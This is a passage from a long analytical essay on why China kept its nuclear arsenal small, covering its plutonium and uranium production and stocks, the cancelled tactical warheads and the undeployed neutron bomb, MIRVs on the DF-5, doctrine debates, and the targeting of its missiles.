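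The push for more material in the 1970s suggests that China's leaders did not always want only a few weapons. China was also building a third plutonium reactor at Plant 816, a complex of caves under a mountain near Chongqing. More than 60,000 soldiers and scientists worked on the complex, which could reportedly withstand a one-megaton explosion. The reactor was meant as a backup for Jiuquan, and when the digging went too slowly, China rushed to build the Guangyuan reactor instead. Beijing feared Soviet strikes on its nuclear plants in 1969, so it may have wanted spare reactors even if it planned only a small arsenal. The number of reactors is therefore a poor guide to how many weapons it wanted. The order to increase output at both working reactors is harder to explain by fear of an attack.

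### Why did production stop?

China suspended construction of Plant 816 in June 1982, when about 85 percent of the civil engineering was finished and more than 60 percent of the equipment was in place. It cancelled the project two years later. The reactor would have had the same power as the other two, so it could have made enough plutonium for about 40 more warheads a year.

By then military production was already shrinking. In April 1979 the nuclear ministry proposed turning the industry towards civilian work, and in October it asked for permission to export enriched uranium. Deng agreed immediately. Lanzhou stopped making weapons uranium around 1980. In November 1982 the central government approved new principles under which the industry still had to meet military needs, but was to work on technology and weapon performance instead of quantity.

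In August 1987 a government meeting under Li Peng, then vice premier, decided to "close the reactor and stop reprocessing" at Jiuquan. The Guangyuan plant got a similar order the same month. According to Zhang, both reactors had already shut down, so the meeting mostly confirmed what had happened. Zhang infers from the general policy and from conversations with Chinese experts that Heping also stopped making uranium for weapons in 1987. The date when plutonium production ended is less certain. According to one Chinese account, military production at Guangyuan stopped in 1988, while the International Panel on Fissile Materials dates the end of all plutonium production to about 1990.

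Chinese sources offer three kinds of reason for stopping production: the military had enough, the world looked safer, and the nuclear industry had to support itself through civilian work. The first matters most for the restraint explanation. In his December 2026 article, Zhang writes that China stopped producing nuclear materials and halted missile building because leaders judged the force of the 1980s sufficient. The timing fits quite well, because the missiles that could reach Moscow entered service in 1980 and 1981 and the government cut its requirements for nuclear materials after 1981. But the 1982 principles could mean either that China had enough or that it couldn't pay for more, and Deng was cutting nearly everything military in those years.

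China also stopped making plutonium partly because its leaders saw less danger of war. Deng had concluded that there would be no large world war for twenty years, and an account quoted in Swegle and Yeaw's *China's Historical Plutonium Production* links the 1987 decision at Guangyuan to a reduced threat. The reduced threat helps explain why China cut production, but not why it stopped completely, since its leaders could have made less instead.

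Civilian conversion is a weaker explanation for the end of plutonium production than it seems, because the reactors were meant to keep making plutonium while they generated electricity. Work to convert the Guangyuan reactor probably began in 1984. By some accounts it was finished in 1986, but the reactor never ran again because of the disaster at Chernobyl, which also used a graphite reactor. The disaster may therefore have helped end China's plutonium production, though a government desperate for plutonium would probably have restarted the reactor anyway.

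All these reasons favored stopping in the 1980s, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered most. Better evidence is that China apparently didn't start again for about thirty years, even after it had plenty of money and had been through the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96. Restarting would have been fairly easy for uranium. The Heping plant never closed, and by 2004 its capacity had grown by almost half. It could have made about 1.2 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for about 60 modern warheads. Zhang assumes it was enriching uranium for submarines and other uses instead, and he admits that his estimate of the stock is much too low if the plant was secretly making weapons uranium.

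### How large is the stock?

For uranium, Zhang first estimated the capacity of the two enrichment plants from scattered clues. For example, according to a Chinese source, the Russian centrifuge plant at Lanzhou, with a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year, had twice the capacity of the old diffusion plant. According to another, the old plant's capacity had grown to 2.5 times the original. The old plant had therefore grown from about 100,000 to 250,000 SWU a year.

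Zhang's yearly estimates add up to 3.38 million SWU by 1987. He subtracted about 0.5 million for submarine fuel, research reactors and the extra work of enriching uranium that had already been through a reactor, and almost 0.2 million for nuclear tests and losses. The losses include 50 kg of HEU that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan said China gave Pakistan, though many Chinese experts doubt his claim. This left 2.7 million SWU, equivalent to about 14 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, give or take 3 tonnes. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much uranium-235 the plants left in their waste.

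Zhang estimated China's plutonium the same way. The two reactors could have made about 3.4 tonnes, which he reduced to 3.2 tonnes because China also used the reactors to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion in a warhead's first stage. He then subtracted about 160 kg for processing losses and 200 kg for tests, which left about 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.6. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that these stocks include material already in warheads.

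In 2011, *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* gave a much lower estimate for plutonium of about 1.8 tonnes, give or take 0.5, largely because Zhang and others then assumed that each reactor had a power of 250 megawatts. Chinese publications that he found later put it at 600 megawatts. His central estimate therefore rose by 60 percent, although China had made no new plutonium. In 1999 the US Department of Energy had estimated the stock at 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes, a range that includes Zhang's old figure and almost reaches his new one.

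In 2021 John Swegle and Christopher Yeaw, two American nuclear weapons analysts, argued that even the new figure could be too low. They accepted most of Zhang's model but questioned its assumptions that both reactors halved their output after 1979 and that the Guangyuan reactor stopped in 1984. If both ran at their 1979 rate until they closed, and Guangyuan closed at the end of 1987, the estimate of total production rises from 3,450 to 5,200 kg.

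Swegle and Yeaw are right that nobody has documented a cut of exactly half. But Chinese accounts say that plutonium output at Jiuquan fell rapidly in the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with a reactor running at its peak until the end. Swegle and Yeaw describe their result as an upper limit, and it seems best to use it that way. Their figure is for total production, and about 4.6 tonnes would remain in stock after similar deductions for tritium, losses and tests.

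In 2013, Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, and Tatiana Anichkina gave the highest estimate, suggesting that China could have made 6.3 to 9.2 tonnes of plutonium. They relied on unnamed Russian scientists who said the Guangyuan reactor could make 280 kg a year. Swegle and Yeaw, who had no obvious reason to favour a low estimate, calculated that to make that much, even at the power the Russians claimed, the reactor would have had to run 365 days a year, with no time to change the fuel.

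### How many warheads is that?

How many bombs China could have made depends on how much plutonium each warhead contains, which China keeps secret. Zhang has assumed 4 kg. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used a little over 6 kg, and China's older designs may have needed more than its newer ones. The table shows how many warheads could be made from each stock and how much of it the 290 warheads of 2019 would have used.

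| Plutonium stock | Warheads at 4 kg | Warheads at 6 kg | Share used by 290 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 tonnes (Zhang, 2011) | 450 | 300 | 64% at 4 kg, 97% at 6 kg |
| 2.3 tonnes (low end, 2017) | 575 | 383 | 50% at 4 kg, 76% at 6 kg |
| 2.9 tonnes (Zhang, 2017) | 725 | 483 | 40% at 4 kg, 60% at 6 kg |
| 3.5 tonnes (high end, 2017) | 875 | 583 | 33% at 4 kg, 50% at 6 kg |
| 4.6 tonnes (from Swegle and Yeaw) | 1,150 | 767 | 25% at 4 kg, 38% at 6 kg |

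If Zhang's 2017 estimate of China's plutonium stock is right and each warhead used 4 kg, China had enough for two and a half times as many warheads as it had in 2019. At 6 kg each, it had enough for two-thirds more. Plutonium looks like the limit only if the 2011 estimate is right and each warhead used 6 kg.

The first row shows the basis for a figure of about 450 warheads that was common for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production* assumed that China had made 2 tonnes of plutonium and used 0.2 tonnes in tests, leaving enough for 450 warheads at 4 kg each. It concluded that China's stock limited any expansion. In July 2020, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment also gave a best estimate of about 450, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 34*. He thought this roughly matched the Pentagon's view that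 China had enough material to double its stockpile, which the Pentagon put in the low 200s.

Choosing the other end of each range gives a higher number. In July 2026, Schneider cited Swegle and Yeaw for the claim that China had enough plutonium for 860 to 1,300 warheads. Both numbers are based on 4 kg per warhead, without subtracting the plutonium China lost or used in tests. Swegle and Yeaw's own figures are 540 and 810 if each warhead contains as much plutonium as the Nagasaki bomb.

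Uranium may be the tighter limit. Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, estimates that the old stocks contain enough plutonium for about 830 modern warheads but enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) for only about 700, at 20 kg per warhead. The 290 warheads of 2019 would then have used about 41 percent of the HEU, almost the same share as for plutonium.

China had too little plutonium and HEU for a very large hidden arsenal. When a project at Georgetown University suggested that China might have 3,000 warheads, the Federation of American Scientists' *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* replied that these would need 9–12 tonnes of plutonium and 45–75 tonnes of HEU, at least three times China's probable stock of either. China was also far from being able to match the superpowers. The United States made about 1,000 tonnes of HEU in its diffusion plants, compared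 with about 15 tonnes in China. At 20 kg each, 1,000 tonnes would be enough for 50,000 warheads, although some of it went into other uses.

China was closer to running out of plutonium in the 1980s if the older estimate of its arsenal is right. At 6 kg each, the 425 warheads in that estimate for 1985 would have used almost 90 percent of the 2.9 tonnes, and the arsenal might have stopped growing for lack of plutonium. The 222 warheads in the later estimate would have used less than half. Norris and Kristensen eventually gave up their higher figure, so the lower one is more likely. In either case, China was closing its reactors, which would have been an odd response to a shortage.

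### Spare material or a reserve?

China's leaders may have seen the unused material as a reserve. Zhang calculates that the other nuclear-armed states he compares hold enough material for 3.5 to 4.6 times their current arsenals, and that before 2016 China had enough plutonium for about 3.5 to 4 times its own. Zhou Enlai wanted reserves in the late 1960s. If his successors did too, they may have thought they could prudently build only a few hundred warheads from a stock of this size.

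The comparison with other countries is a bit misleading, though, because the United States and Russia have so much material left over mainly from dismantling thousands of warheads, not from planning a reserve. A reserve is useful only if a government might want more weapons later. If China held its material back as a reserve, then its leaders had not decided that a few hundred warheads would always be enough.

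In the December 2026 article, Zhang calls fissile material "a weaker constraint than often assumed". He is writing about the current buildup, for which China may also be making new HEU, but the description also fits the years from about 1980 to 2019. China could have roughly doubled its arsenal with material it already owned. An arsenal of thousands would have required more, and China's own decision to stop production made that a real constraint. Chinese engineers began dismantling the plutonium reactors after 1990, so a leader who wanted 2,000 warheads in 2005 would have had to build new reactors first.

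## Which weapons and doctrines did China's leaders turn down?

When a country doesn't have a weapon, outsiders usually can't tell whether its leaders didn't want it or its engineers couldn't build it. A weapon that engineers tested successfully but the army never received is much better evidence of restraint, because the test shows that the country could build it, and by then the government has already paid for the research.

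Restraint isn't the only possible reason for a country to forgo a nuclear weapon. It may have no missile to carry the weapon or too little material to make it in quantity, or the enemy may no longer be a threat. The clearest case of China turning down a weapon is the neutron bomb, which it tested successfully in 1988 and seems never to have deployed. It also cancelled two tactical warheads during development, and it put MIRVs on the DF-5 only around 2015, long after it probably could have.

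### The two tactical warheads

After the border clashes of 1969, the Chinese military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion, according to Zhang. It had good reason to want them. Soviet forces along the border grew to 54 divisions by the early 1980s, and China's army was in poor shape. China's nuclear missiles threatened cities and bases, but Moscow might have doubted that Beijing would respond to a tank invasion by firing one at a Soviet city and losing Chinese cities in return. A threat to use small nuclear weapons against the tanks would have been more credible.

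China started work on two types of tactical warhead under Mao, but Deng and like-minded officials ended both projects. Zhao, drawing on Zhang's history of the weapons program, writes that they objected to the low threshold for using such weapons, which conflicted with China's need to focus on deterrence. A commander with small nuclear weapons who sees a tank column coming will be tempted to use them early, and China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

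Limited resources could explain the cancellation almost as well. In December 1977 the Central Military Commission and the State Council, China's cabinet, decided to give conventional weapons priority over nuclear ones, reversing twenty years of policy. The warhead designers were already struggling to shrink the warheads for the DF-4 and DF-5, so dropping two other designs would have freed people for more urgent work.

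It's harder to say whether immature technology played a part, since nobody knows how well an unfinished warhead would have worked. China did have some means of delivering small weapons. Ray (2015), in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, reports that in 1973 or 1974 American intelligence spotted launch sites for short-range missiles covering possible invasion routes through Mongolia and Xinjiang, though probably for no more than ten launchers. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought in 1984 that China's aircraft were too old to get through modern air defences.

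Zhao doesn't say when Deng cancelled the warheads, and the date matters a lot for judging the role of the Soviet threat. If it was around 1980, when Soviet divisions were massed on the border and Soviet troops had just invaded Afghanistan, Deng turned down these weapons when China seemed to need them most. He may no longer have needed them if it was in the late 1980s. The reason Zhao gives concerns the weapons rather than the enemy, which suggests that China chose restraint, but Zhao took it from Zhang, who relied on Chinese sources.

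China may also have kept some tactical weapons. In 1982 a Chinese defence official reportedly told a French delegation that China had none at "ground division or below". Higher commands could still have held some.

### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that produces more radiation and less blast than an ordinary one, so it can kill soldiers while destroying less of their surroundings. When the Washington Post revealed American plans for such a weapon in June 1977, Soviet propagandists called it the "perfect capitalist bomb" because it killed people and spared property.

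Ray reconstructed China's program from weapon scientists' biographies, Chinese newspapers and declassified American intelligence. These are the main events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1977 | The Ninth Academy, China's nuclear weapons laboratory, receives an order to begin research |
| September 1977 | Zhang Aiping publishes a poem in the People's Daily with the line "Neutron bombs are not difficult" |
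| 1979 | Liu Huaqiu, a specialist in the program, writes a classified review of the weapon |
| 1980 | Zhang Aiping tells a visiting American physicist that China needs it against a Soviet invasion |
| 1982–84 | China conducts five tests related to the neutron bomb and to smaller warheads |
| December 1984 | The last of these tests proves the main principles; China then stops testing for 30 months |
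| September 1985 | Zhang Aiping retires from the Central Military Commission |
| 1986 | Weapon scientists ask the Party's Central Committee for faster testing, and it agrees |
| September 1988 | China successfully tests a neutron bomb design |

It isn't clear who first proposed the weapon. Zhou Guangzhao, the Ninth Academy's director, reportedly concluded that China needed it to avoid nuclear blackmail, and he sent his wife and a colleague to explain the idea to higher agencies. Zhang Aiping, who then ran the strategic weapons programs, was its strongest supporter. Deng probably wanted it partly because the superpowers had it. In 1966 he had told the academy's staff, "What others have already done, we also must do". The Soviet Union's obvious alarm at China's interest may have made the weapon more appealing.

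Several scientists opposed the bomb. Huang Zuqia, China's leading neutron physicist, argued in 1977 that it had few uses and wouldn't work against tanks with special armour. Others worried that it would delay the smaller missile warheads. Yu Min, who led the theoretical work on both, turned down a job at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, partly because he didn't expect the leaders to let him go. The designers got around the shortage of people by studying problems that both weapons shared, such as how to make a smaller first stage.

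In 1980 General Zhang Aiping told the Los Alamos physicist George Keyworth that Americans had no use for the neutron bomb, but "We need to bowl neutron bombs over the Soviet border." This remark fits poorly with the view that China chose restraint. Yet a year later Zhang gave the speech about "a certain power to strike back", which is some of the best evidence for a Chinese strategy of assured retaliation.

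Ray points out that Chinese planners expected the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons early in a war, in which case China would not have used them first. Zhang may also have hoped that Moscow would hear of the remark. But Fravel and Medeiros write that senior Chinese leaders never saw nuclear weapons as a means of fighting wars, and Zhang seems to have been an exception.

### Why did China leave it on the shelf?

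Zhao writes that Deng and his colleagues decided against deploying the neutron bomb for the same reason they had cancelled the tactical warheads. Liu Huaqiu made the most detailed Chinese case against the weapon in *China and the Neutron Bomb* (1988) and two magazine articles the same year. According to Ray's summary, Liu argued that the bomb contradicted China's no-first-use policy, cost too much and required too much plutonium and tritium. He also argued that precision-guided conventional weapons would be better value, and that a bomb designed to spare property was pointless on a border where one could "drive a couple of hours and not even spot a bird".

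Liu still wanted China to master the technology and keep it as a "technology reserve". Ray thinks China did roughly this, matching other countries' capabilities but putting off deciding whether to deploy the weapon, so that it could return to it if the situation changed. Postponing the decision is a weaker kind of restraint than deciding never to have the weapon.

Cost doesn't explain the decision very well, because China had paid for the research when it was very short of money. Production would have cost more. In 1981 the army's newspaper repeated a foreign estimate of $900,000 per warhead. At that price a hundred would have cost $90 million, which seems affordable even if China's real costs were a few times higher.

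Tritium was probably a more serious problem. Half of it decays roughly every 12 years, so a country with many neutron bombs has to keep making it, and by 1988 China had shut down the reactors that made it. A large stock of neutron bombs might have required another reactor. But the shutdown was largely a choice, and a small stock would have needed much less tritium.

Immature technology is a poor explanation after 1988. After one successful test, China still had to fit the bomb to a missile or aircraft before soldiers could use it. The CIA thought in 1996 that China probably intended it for a short-range missile. China had such missiles in the 1990s, so it could probably have fitted the bomb to one if its leaders had wanted to.

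The fading Soviet threat is the most convincing explanation other than restraint. By 1985 the Soviet army was stuck in Afghanistan and Deng was predicting 10 to 15 years of peace. Eight months after the 1988 test, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev visited Beijing and the two countries restored normal relations. Even a leader who liked battlefield nuclear weapons might have seen little reason to deploy this one.

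But the lower threat doesn't explain why China finished the bomb. According to Ray, China was arguably safer in 1986 than at any time since 1949, yet its leaders approved more testing that year. The scientists had persuaded them that a test ban might be coming and that China had to complete its designs first. China seems to have cared more about knowing how to build the weapon than about having it.

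Fravel and Medeiros suggest that China's leaders may also have been unwilling to let officers in the field decide when to use a nuclear weapon. Ray finds this unconvincing because China's mobile missiles raised the same problem, and China dealt with it by storing the warheads separately. But separate storage works much better for a missile that can wait days before retaliating than for a weapon that has to stop tanks before they get past. The worry about control may well have mattered more for the neutron bomb than for the missiles.

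Other countries were also reluctant to deploy the neutron bomb. President Carter postponed production in 1978, and Reagan restarted it but kept the weapons in the United States. France had tested a neutron bomb but hadn't decided whether to produce it when Liu wrote, and the Soviet Union claimed to have tested one but never produced it. So a government with more than 20,000 other warheads also hesitated. The Chinese decision is good evidence that China's leaders could leave a working weapon undeployed, but it doesn't show that they were more restrained than other governments, and it can't explain much of the difference in arsenal size.

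### Multiple warheads on the DF-5

We know much less about how China decided on MIRVs than about how it decided on the neutron bomb. Who made the MIRV decision, and why, is still mostly guesswork, so the best evidence is the timing.

Cost doesn't easily explain the delay, because putting more warheads on existing missiles is one of the cheapest ways to enlarge a force. With three warheads each, twenty DF-5s could have threatened the United States with 60 warheads instead of 20, without any new silos.

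Immature technology is a good explanation for why the DF-5 carried only one warhead until the mid-1990s. Its original warhead was too heavy for the missile to carry two. Once China had lighter warheads, it still needed equipment to release each one on its own path. If American intelligence was right in 1999 that China could already do this, immature technology explains less well why the DF-5 kept a single warhead for the next fifteen years or so.

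The Soviet threat does little to explain China's adoption of MIRVs, since it was gone long before China had suitable warheads. American missile defences probably mattered more, because MIRVs help the missiles that survive an attack get past interceptors. They don't make a missile in a silo any harder to destroy, and they make it a more attractive target, since one incoming warhead might destroy three.

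Suppose two DF-5s survive an attack and American defences have a 75 percent chance of stopping each warhead. If each missile carries one warhead, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.75², or 44 percent. With three warheads each, it is 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a government that wanted only to be able to retaliate might ignore MIRVs for years and then want them once it took missile defence seriously.

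The long delay is therefore decent evidence that China didn't add warheads just because it could, but not that it rejected MIRVs. In 2016 China tested the mobile DF-41 with two warheads, according to *Chinese Approaches to Nuclear Warfighting*, and the missile may be able to carry up to ten. China may have treated MIRVs much as it treated the neutron bomb, as something to learn how to build and perhaps deploy later, though it did go on to deploy MIRVs.

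### Did Chinese strategists want a force for limited nuclear war?

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston found in *China's New "Old Thinking"* (1995) that some Chinese military writers had come to favour limited deterrence over the previous five to ten years. They wanted a very different nuclear force from the one China had. They argued that no enemy would start a nuclear war with China that it couldn't expect to win at any level of the fighting.

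Limited deterrence would have required a lot of new equipment:

- more tactical, regional and long-range nuclear weapons, which China could move around and use early in a crisis;
- enough accuracy to hit the enemy's own nuclear forces, and the ability to get through missile defences;
- satellites to give warning of an attack, and probably some missile defences for China itself.

China didn't have the capabilities for limited war-fighting in 1995. Johnston wrote that the straightforward prediction was a visible shift towards it over the next decade or so, though not necessarily a sudden jump in warhead numbers. He thought the main obstacles were budgets and arms control, not Chinese doctrine. On this account, lack of means largely explains the small arsenal, because China's strategists wanted more than the country had.

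In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (1996), Johnston estimated that China had the technical capacity to double or triple its nuclear forces. He assumed it had about 300 strategic warheads, which implies a total of roughly 600 to 900. The estimate slightly weakens the case that China lacked the means for a larger arsenal, because China apparently left much of that capacity unused for more than twenty years.

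Hua replied in 1998 that China's aims were limited and that "limited development" described its missile program better than "limited deterrence". He said the writers Johnston cited were still thinking in Cold War terms and did not represent the accepted views of the armed forces. As evidence, he cited guidelines that General Liu Huaqing, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, had issued in August 1993. Hua read them as an implicit criticism of these writers because Liu told the army not to pursue unrealistic goals or measure everything against the most advanced countries.

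Hua also quoted the strategist Cao Lugong, who had written a commentary on the guidelines. Cao thought that competing with a superpower was the trap that had destroyed the Soviet Union. He argued that because the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and space, China should not compete in those fields and should concentrate on conventional and tactical missiles for local wars.

Hua's argument supports the restraint explanation less than his title suggests. In the guidelines, Liu Huaqing blamed the army's backward weapons mainly on a lack of money. Hua himself criticized Johnston for paying too little attention to China's limited economic and technological capabilities. Even Cao's argument starts from American superiority. A country with "limited aims" of this kind might well adopt larger ones as it grew richer.

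### Did the strategists speak for the government?

Johnston had better sources than Hua. He used books and journals that circulated only inside the military, so they weren't written to impress foreigners, while Hua was writing for American readers and clearly wanted to reassure them. Johnston found no explicit rejection of limited deterrence in his sources and no endorsement of minimum deterrence, which is rather striking if minimum deterrence was really China's strategy.

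But officers can write about weapons they would like even if no one plans to buy them. Johnston acknowledged that even his restricted sources might not reflect classified doctrine. He also noted that from 1974 to 1987 a leading restricted journal published very few articles on nuclear strategy, apart from those on how to meet a sudden Soviet invasion. So these ideas were fairly new and can't explain the force China built in the 1960s and 1970s.

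Later events are evidence against reading the strategists' views as policy. China's stockpile hardly grew in the ten years after Johnston's article. When China rewrote its military doctrine in the 1990s, the new texts still described only one type of nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack. Fravel and Medeiros say that officials discussed limited deterrence and rejected it, and that senior civilian leaders and top nuclear scientists had the most influence on the outcome. They cite a 2010 personal communication from Johnston.

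Johnston seems to have been right that many military writers wanted limited deterrence, and Hua right that these writers weren't in charge. The rejection of limited deterrence is better evidence of restraint than the leaders' general remarks about needing only a few weapons, because it shows them turning down a strategy that someone had proposed. The evidence would be stronger if we knew why they rejected it. They may have thought limited deterrence was dangerous or useless, or they may not have wanted to pay for satellites and missile defences.

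### An army that had not studied nuclear strategy

Fravel and Medeiros's second explanation for China's small force is the army's lack of expertise, which goes back to the Cultural Revolution. In those years China closed 82 of its 125 military academies, including nearly all the command schools, and a generation of officers received no formal education in strategy. The Academy of Military Sciences, the army's main research institute, had employed about 1,000 people, half of them researchers, but by 1969 its authorized staff was down to 300.

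The Second Artillery set up its first headquarters office for academic research in 1978. Over the next two years it held its first meetings on foreign nuclear forces and on how its own missiles might survive an attack. It published a manual on nuclear campaigns in the mid-1980s, about twenty years after China's first nuclear test.

Secrecy made it hard for others to help. Many Second Artillery officers couldn't tell their families what they specialized in. Civilian ministries knew little about nuclear weapons, and the agencies that knew something didn't share it with each other. This began to change when China joined international disarmament talks around 1980 and needed people who could discuss the subject. The test ban negotiations that began in 1994 made a bigger difference, because different parts of the government had to work out together whether China's force would be adequate without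 further testing.

Party control kept officers from questioning Mao and Deng, and it also affected who led the Second Artillery. When Deng helped make his ally Li Shuiqing its commander in 1977, he remarked that Li lacked experience in artillery. Ray found no evidence that the Second Artillery played any part in the debate over the neutron bomb, even though it was China's nuclear missile force.

All this could have kept the arsenal small by reducing demand. American and Soviet planners drew up detailed plans for nuclear war, and longer target lists gave them a reason to ask for more warheads. Hardly anyone in China's armed forces did this kind of work. Fravel and Medeiros suggest that the military may have assumed its small force was enough, since it hadn't studied what a credible force required.

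The closed academies and the lack of experts were constraints, but of a very different kind from a shortage of plutonium. They limited what the army knew how to ask for, not what the factories could make, and the leaders could have removed them fairly easily. They weren't restraint in any useful sense either, since Mao didn't close the academies to keep the arsenal small.

Party control of the army supports the restraint explanation more than the lack-of-means one. It let the leaders' preference for few weapons prevail, though it didn't give them a reason for that preference. A more independent army might have pressed Mao and Deng for many more weapons, as American generals pressed their presidents.

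The 1990s offer a rough test of how much the lack of expertise mattered. By then the academies were working again, the military had its own nuclear experts and its budget was growing. If a lack of expertise had been the main limit on the arsenal, the arsenal should have started to grow. But Fravel and Medeiros found that China's nuclear strategy barely changed up to about 2010, even though China almost completely rewrote its conventional doctrine. The lack of expertise is probably a better explanation for China's long neglect of its missiles' survival than for its small number of warheads.

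### Is China now building what its military always wanted?

Zhao thinks the armed forces were never deeply committed to restraint. He sees China's current nuclear force as the delayed result of the military's long-held ambitions. From the 1980s onward, he writes, the military showed little resistance to Western ideas such as faster launch, missile defence and a full set of land, sea and air nuclear forces. Modernization was gradual under Jiang Zemin and sped up near the end of Hu Jintao's time in office. Under Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, the military has met few obstacles.

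*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that China has kept its no-first-use policy but has become more interested in tactical nuclear weapons and in launching on early warning. Some earlier evidence fits this finding well. The army's 1987 book on strategy expresses the hope that China will one day be able to launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The writers Johnston cites wanted warning satellites and regional nuclear weapons, and Zhao reports that China has since added lower-yield weapons for limited strikes in its region.

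*Chinese Approaches to Nuclear Warfighting* goes further and argues that in practice China had already moved to a limited war-fighting posture as the technical and organizational barriers fell. This is probably an overstatement, because much of its evidence is mobile missiles, submarines and MIRVs, which are just as useful to a country that only wants to retaliate. It also concedes that only a few Chinese strategists have openly called for such a change.

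Zhao's argument has a similar weakness. Most armed forces want more and better weapons, so one can usually find an old article in favor of whatever a country later builds. That doesn't show that military pressure led to the buildup. Xi may have wanted a larger force for his own reasons, and the military would have been happy to accept it.

If Zhao is right, the restraint came from a few top leaders rather than the Chinese state as a whole. Those leaders could say no and sometimes did, so it was still restraint, but it could end as soon as someone with different views took over.

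## Did China's arsenal follow its adversaries or their arsenals?

In his December 2026 article, Hui Zhang argues that the size and shape of China's small force always depended on which country China's leaders saw as the main threat. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and judged it sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities. It could do almost nothing to the United States, which was close to being an ally by then. According to Zhang, Beijing came to see the United States as the main adversary only after 2011, when a force designed for Soviet targets was no longer good enough.

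On this account, a change of enemy should affect the range of China's missiles and how many it needs to retaliate. It doesn't follow that China would match the size of the enemy's arsenal.

### What the missiles were for

Zhang lists the targets China had in mind for the four missiles in its 1965 plan, when it was on bad terms with both superpowers:

| Missile | Soviet targets | American targets |
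|---|---|---|
| DF-2A | The Soviet Far East | Bases in South Korea and Taiwan |
| DF-3 | Cities | Bases in Japan and the Philippines |
| DF-4 | Moscow | The bomber base on Guam |
| DF-5 | None listed | The continental United States |

The list may slightly simplify the history. China extended the DF-4's range after 1969 to reach Moscow, so Moscow was probably added as a target later.

China's force was better suited to striking the Soviet Union than the United States. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had about 110 DF-3s, 8 DF-4s and 2 DF-5s. Only the DF-5s might have reached the American mainland, and even they may have fallen short of most large cities. But the DF-3 was also by far the easiest of the three to build, so a country limited by its engineering would have had a similar mix.

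The improved DF-5A is harder for Zhang to explain. The original DF-5 could already reach Moscow, so the extra range added in the 1980s was useful mainly against the United States, which was a near-ally while China was working on the upgrade. China's leaders may have been hedging, and they bought very few of the missiles, but they evidently didn't design every missile for their main enemy at the time.

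### The Soviet threats of 1969

If fear of an enemy drove the arsenal, it should have grown fast after the summer of 1969. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013), a history of how China and its enemies judged the Chinese force, describes how seriously Soviet leaders considered a nuclear attack on China. According to a Soviet diplomat who later defected, the defence minister, Marshal Grechko, argued in the Politburo for unrestricted use of nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat. On 18 August another Soviet diplomat asked in Washington how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear plants. American intelligence then observed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can be a sign that aircraft are being readied for an attack.

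China had two H-6 bombers and a small number of DF-2 missiles to strike back with. When Zhou Enlai met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport in September, he said China would resist a preventive war "to the end" but didn't mention nuclear retaliation. Most of the top leaders left Beijing in October, and Marshal Lin Biao put all the armed forces on alert. According to Wu, this is the only time China has put its nuclear forces on alert.

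The Soviets don't seem to have worried about the Chinese bomb either. In 1970 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov said privately that a large nuclear attack on China would mean world war and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. If he was right about Moscow's thinking, China's population and territory deterred an attack, and its nuclear weapons added very little deterrence.

China responded quickly in some ways. It rushed the DF-3's warhead into production, and in both estimates given earlier, the stockpile grew by a larger percentage between 1965 and 1975 than in any later decade up to 2019. This speed fits the threat explanation. The missiles came much more slowly. The DF-3 entered service in May 1971, and China had deployed only about 25 by the mid-1970s.

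Political chaos explains a lot of this. The Central Military Commission appointed General Xiang Shouzhi to command the Second Artillery in July 1967, but nobody announced the appointment or told him, and he was denounced 43 days later without knowing he had the job. Plant 230, which made the stabilizing platforms that guide the DF-5 and its satellite-launching version, produced seven of them from 1971 to 1977. After the Cultural Revolution, it produced five in the first half of 1978, about ten times the earlier rate.

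In 1969, fear of Moscow changed what China tried to build. Its leaders wanted better missiles, but their fear wasn't enough to get the missile industry working well enough to supply them. So 1969 isn't evidence that they calmly stuck to a few weapons under extreme pressure.

### How sure did an attacker have to be?

The DF-3 was a poor weapon by superpower standards, initially taking at least four hours to prepare for launch and travelling with a long line of support trucks. Yet about 25 of them seem to have changed how China's enemies judged its ability to retaliate. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, said that the United States had a "disarming capability" against China, meaning it could destroy China's nuclear force before China could use it. In 1974 American intelligence concluded that China had "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability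 against the USSR".

Wu explains this through first-strike uncertainty, the probability that an attacker who strikes first will still suffer nuclear retaliation. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, had a rule of thumb that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. A country that only has to deter attackers, and has no allies to reassure, can therefore rely on a much lower chance of retaliation.

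Hiding missiles is a cheaper way to create uncertainty about retaliation than building more of them. If an attacker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China has a missile unit nobody has found, it faces at least a 10 percent risk of retaliation, however many warheads it uses.

The Second Artillery kept its mobile missiles underground in peacetime. In outline, the plan was for crews to drive them to hidden positions on warning that an enemy was preparing to attack, and from there to the launch sites. If a satellite was about to pass overhead, the crews would stop and cover the trucks. Another plan was to wait out the attack in the tunnels, then bring the missiles out and fire them. The army finished a large tunnel-building project for this purpose in 1995, after more than ten years of work.

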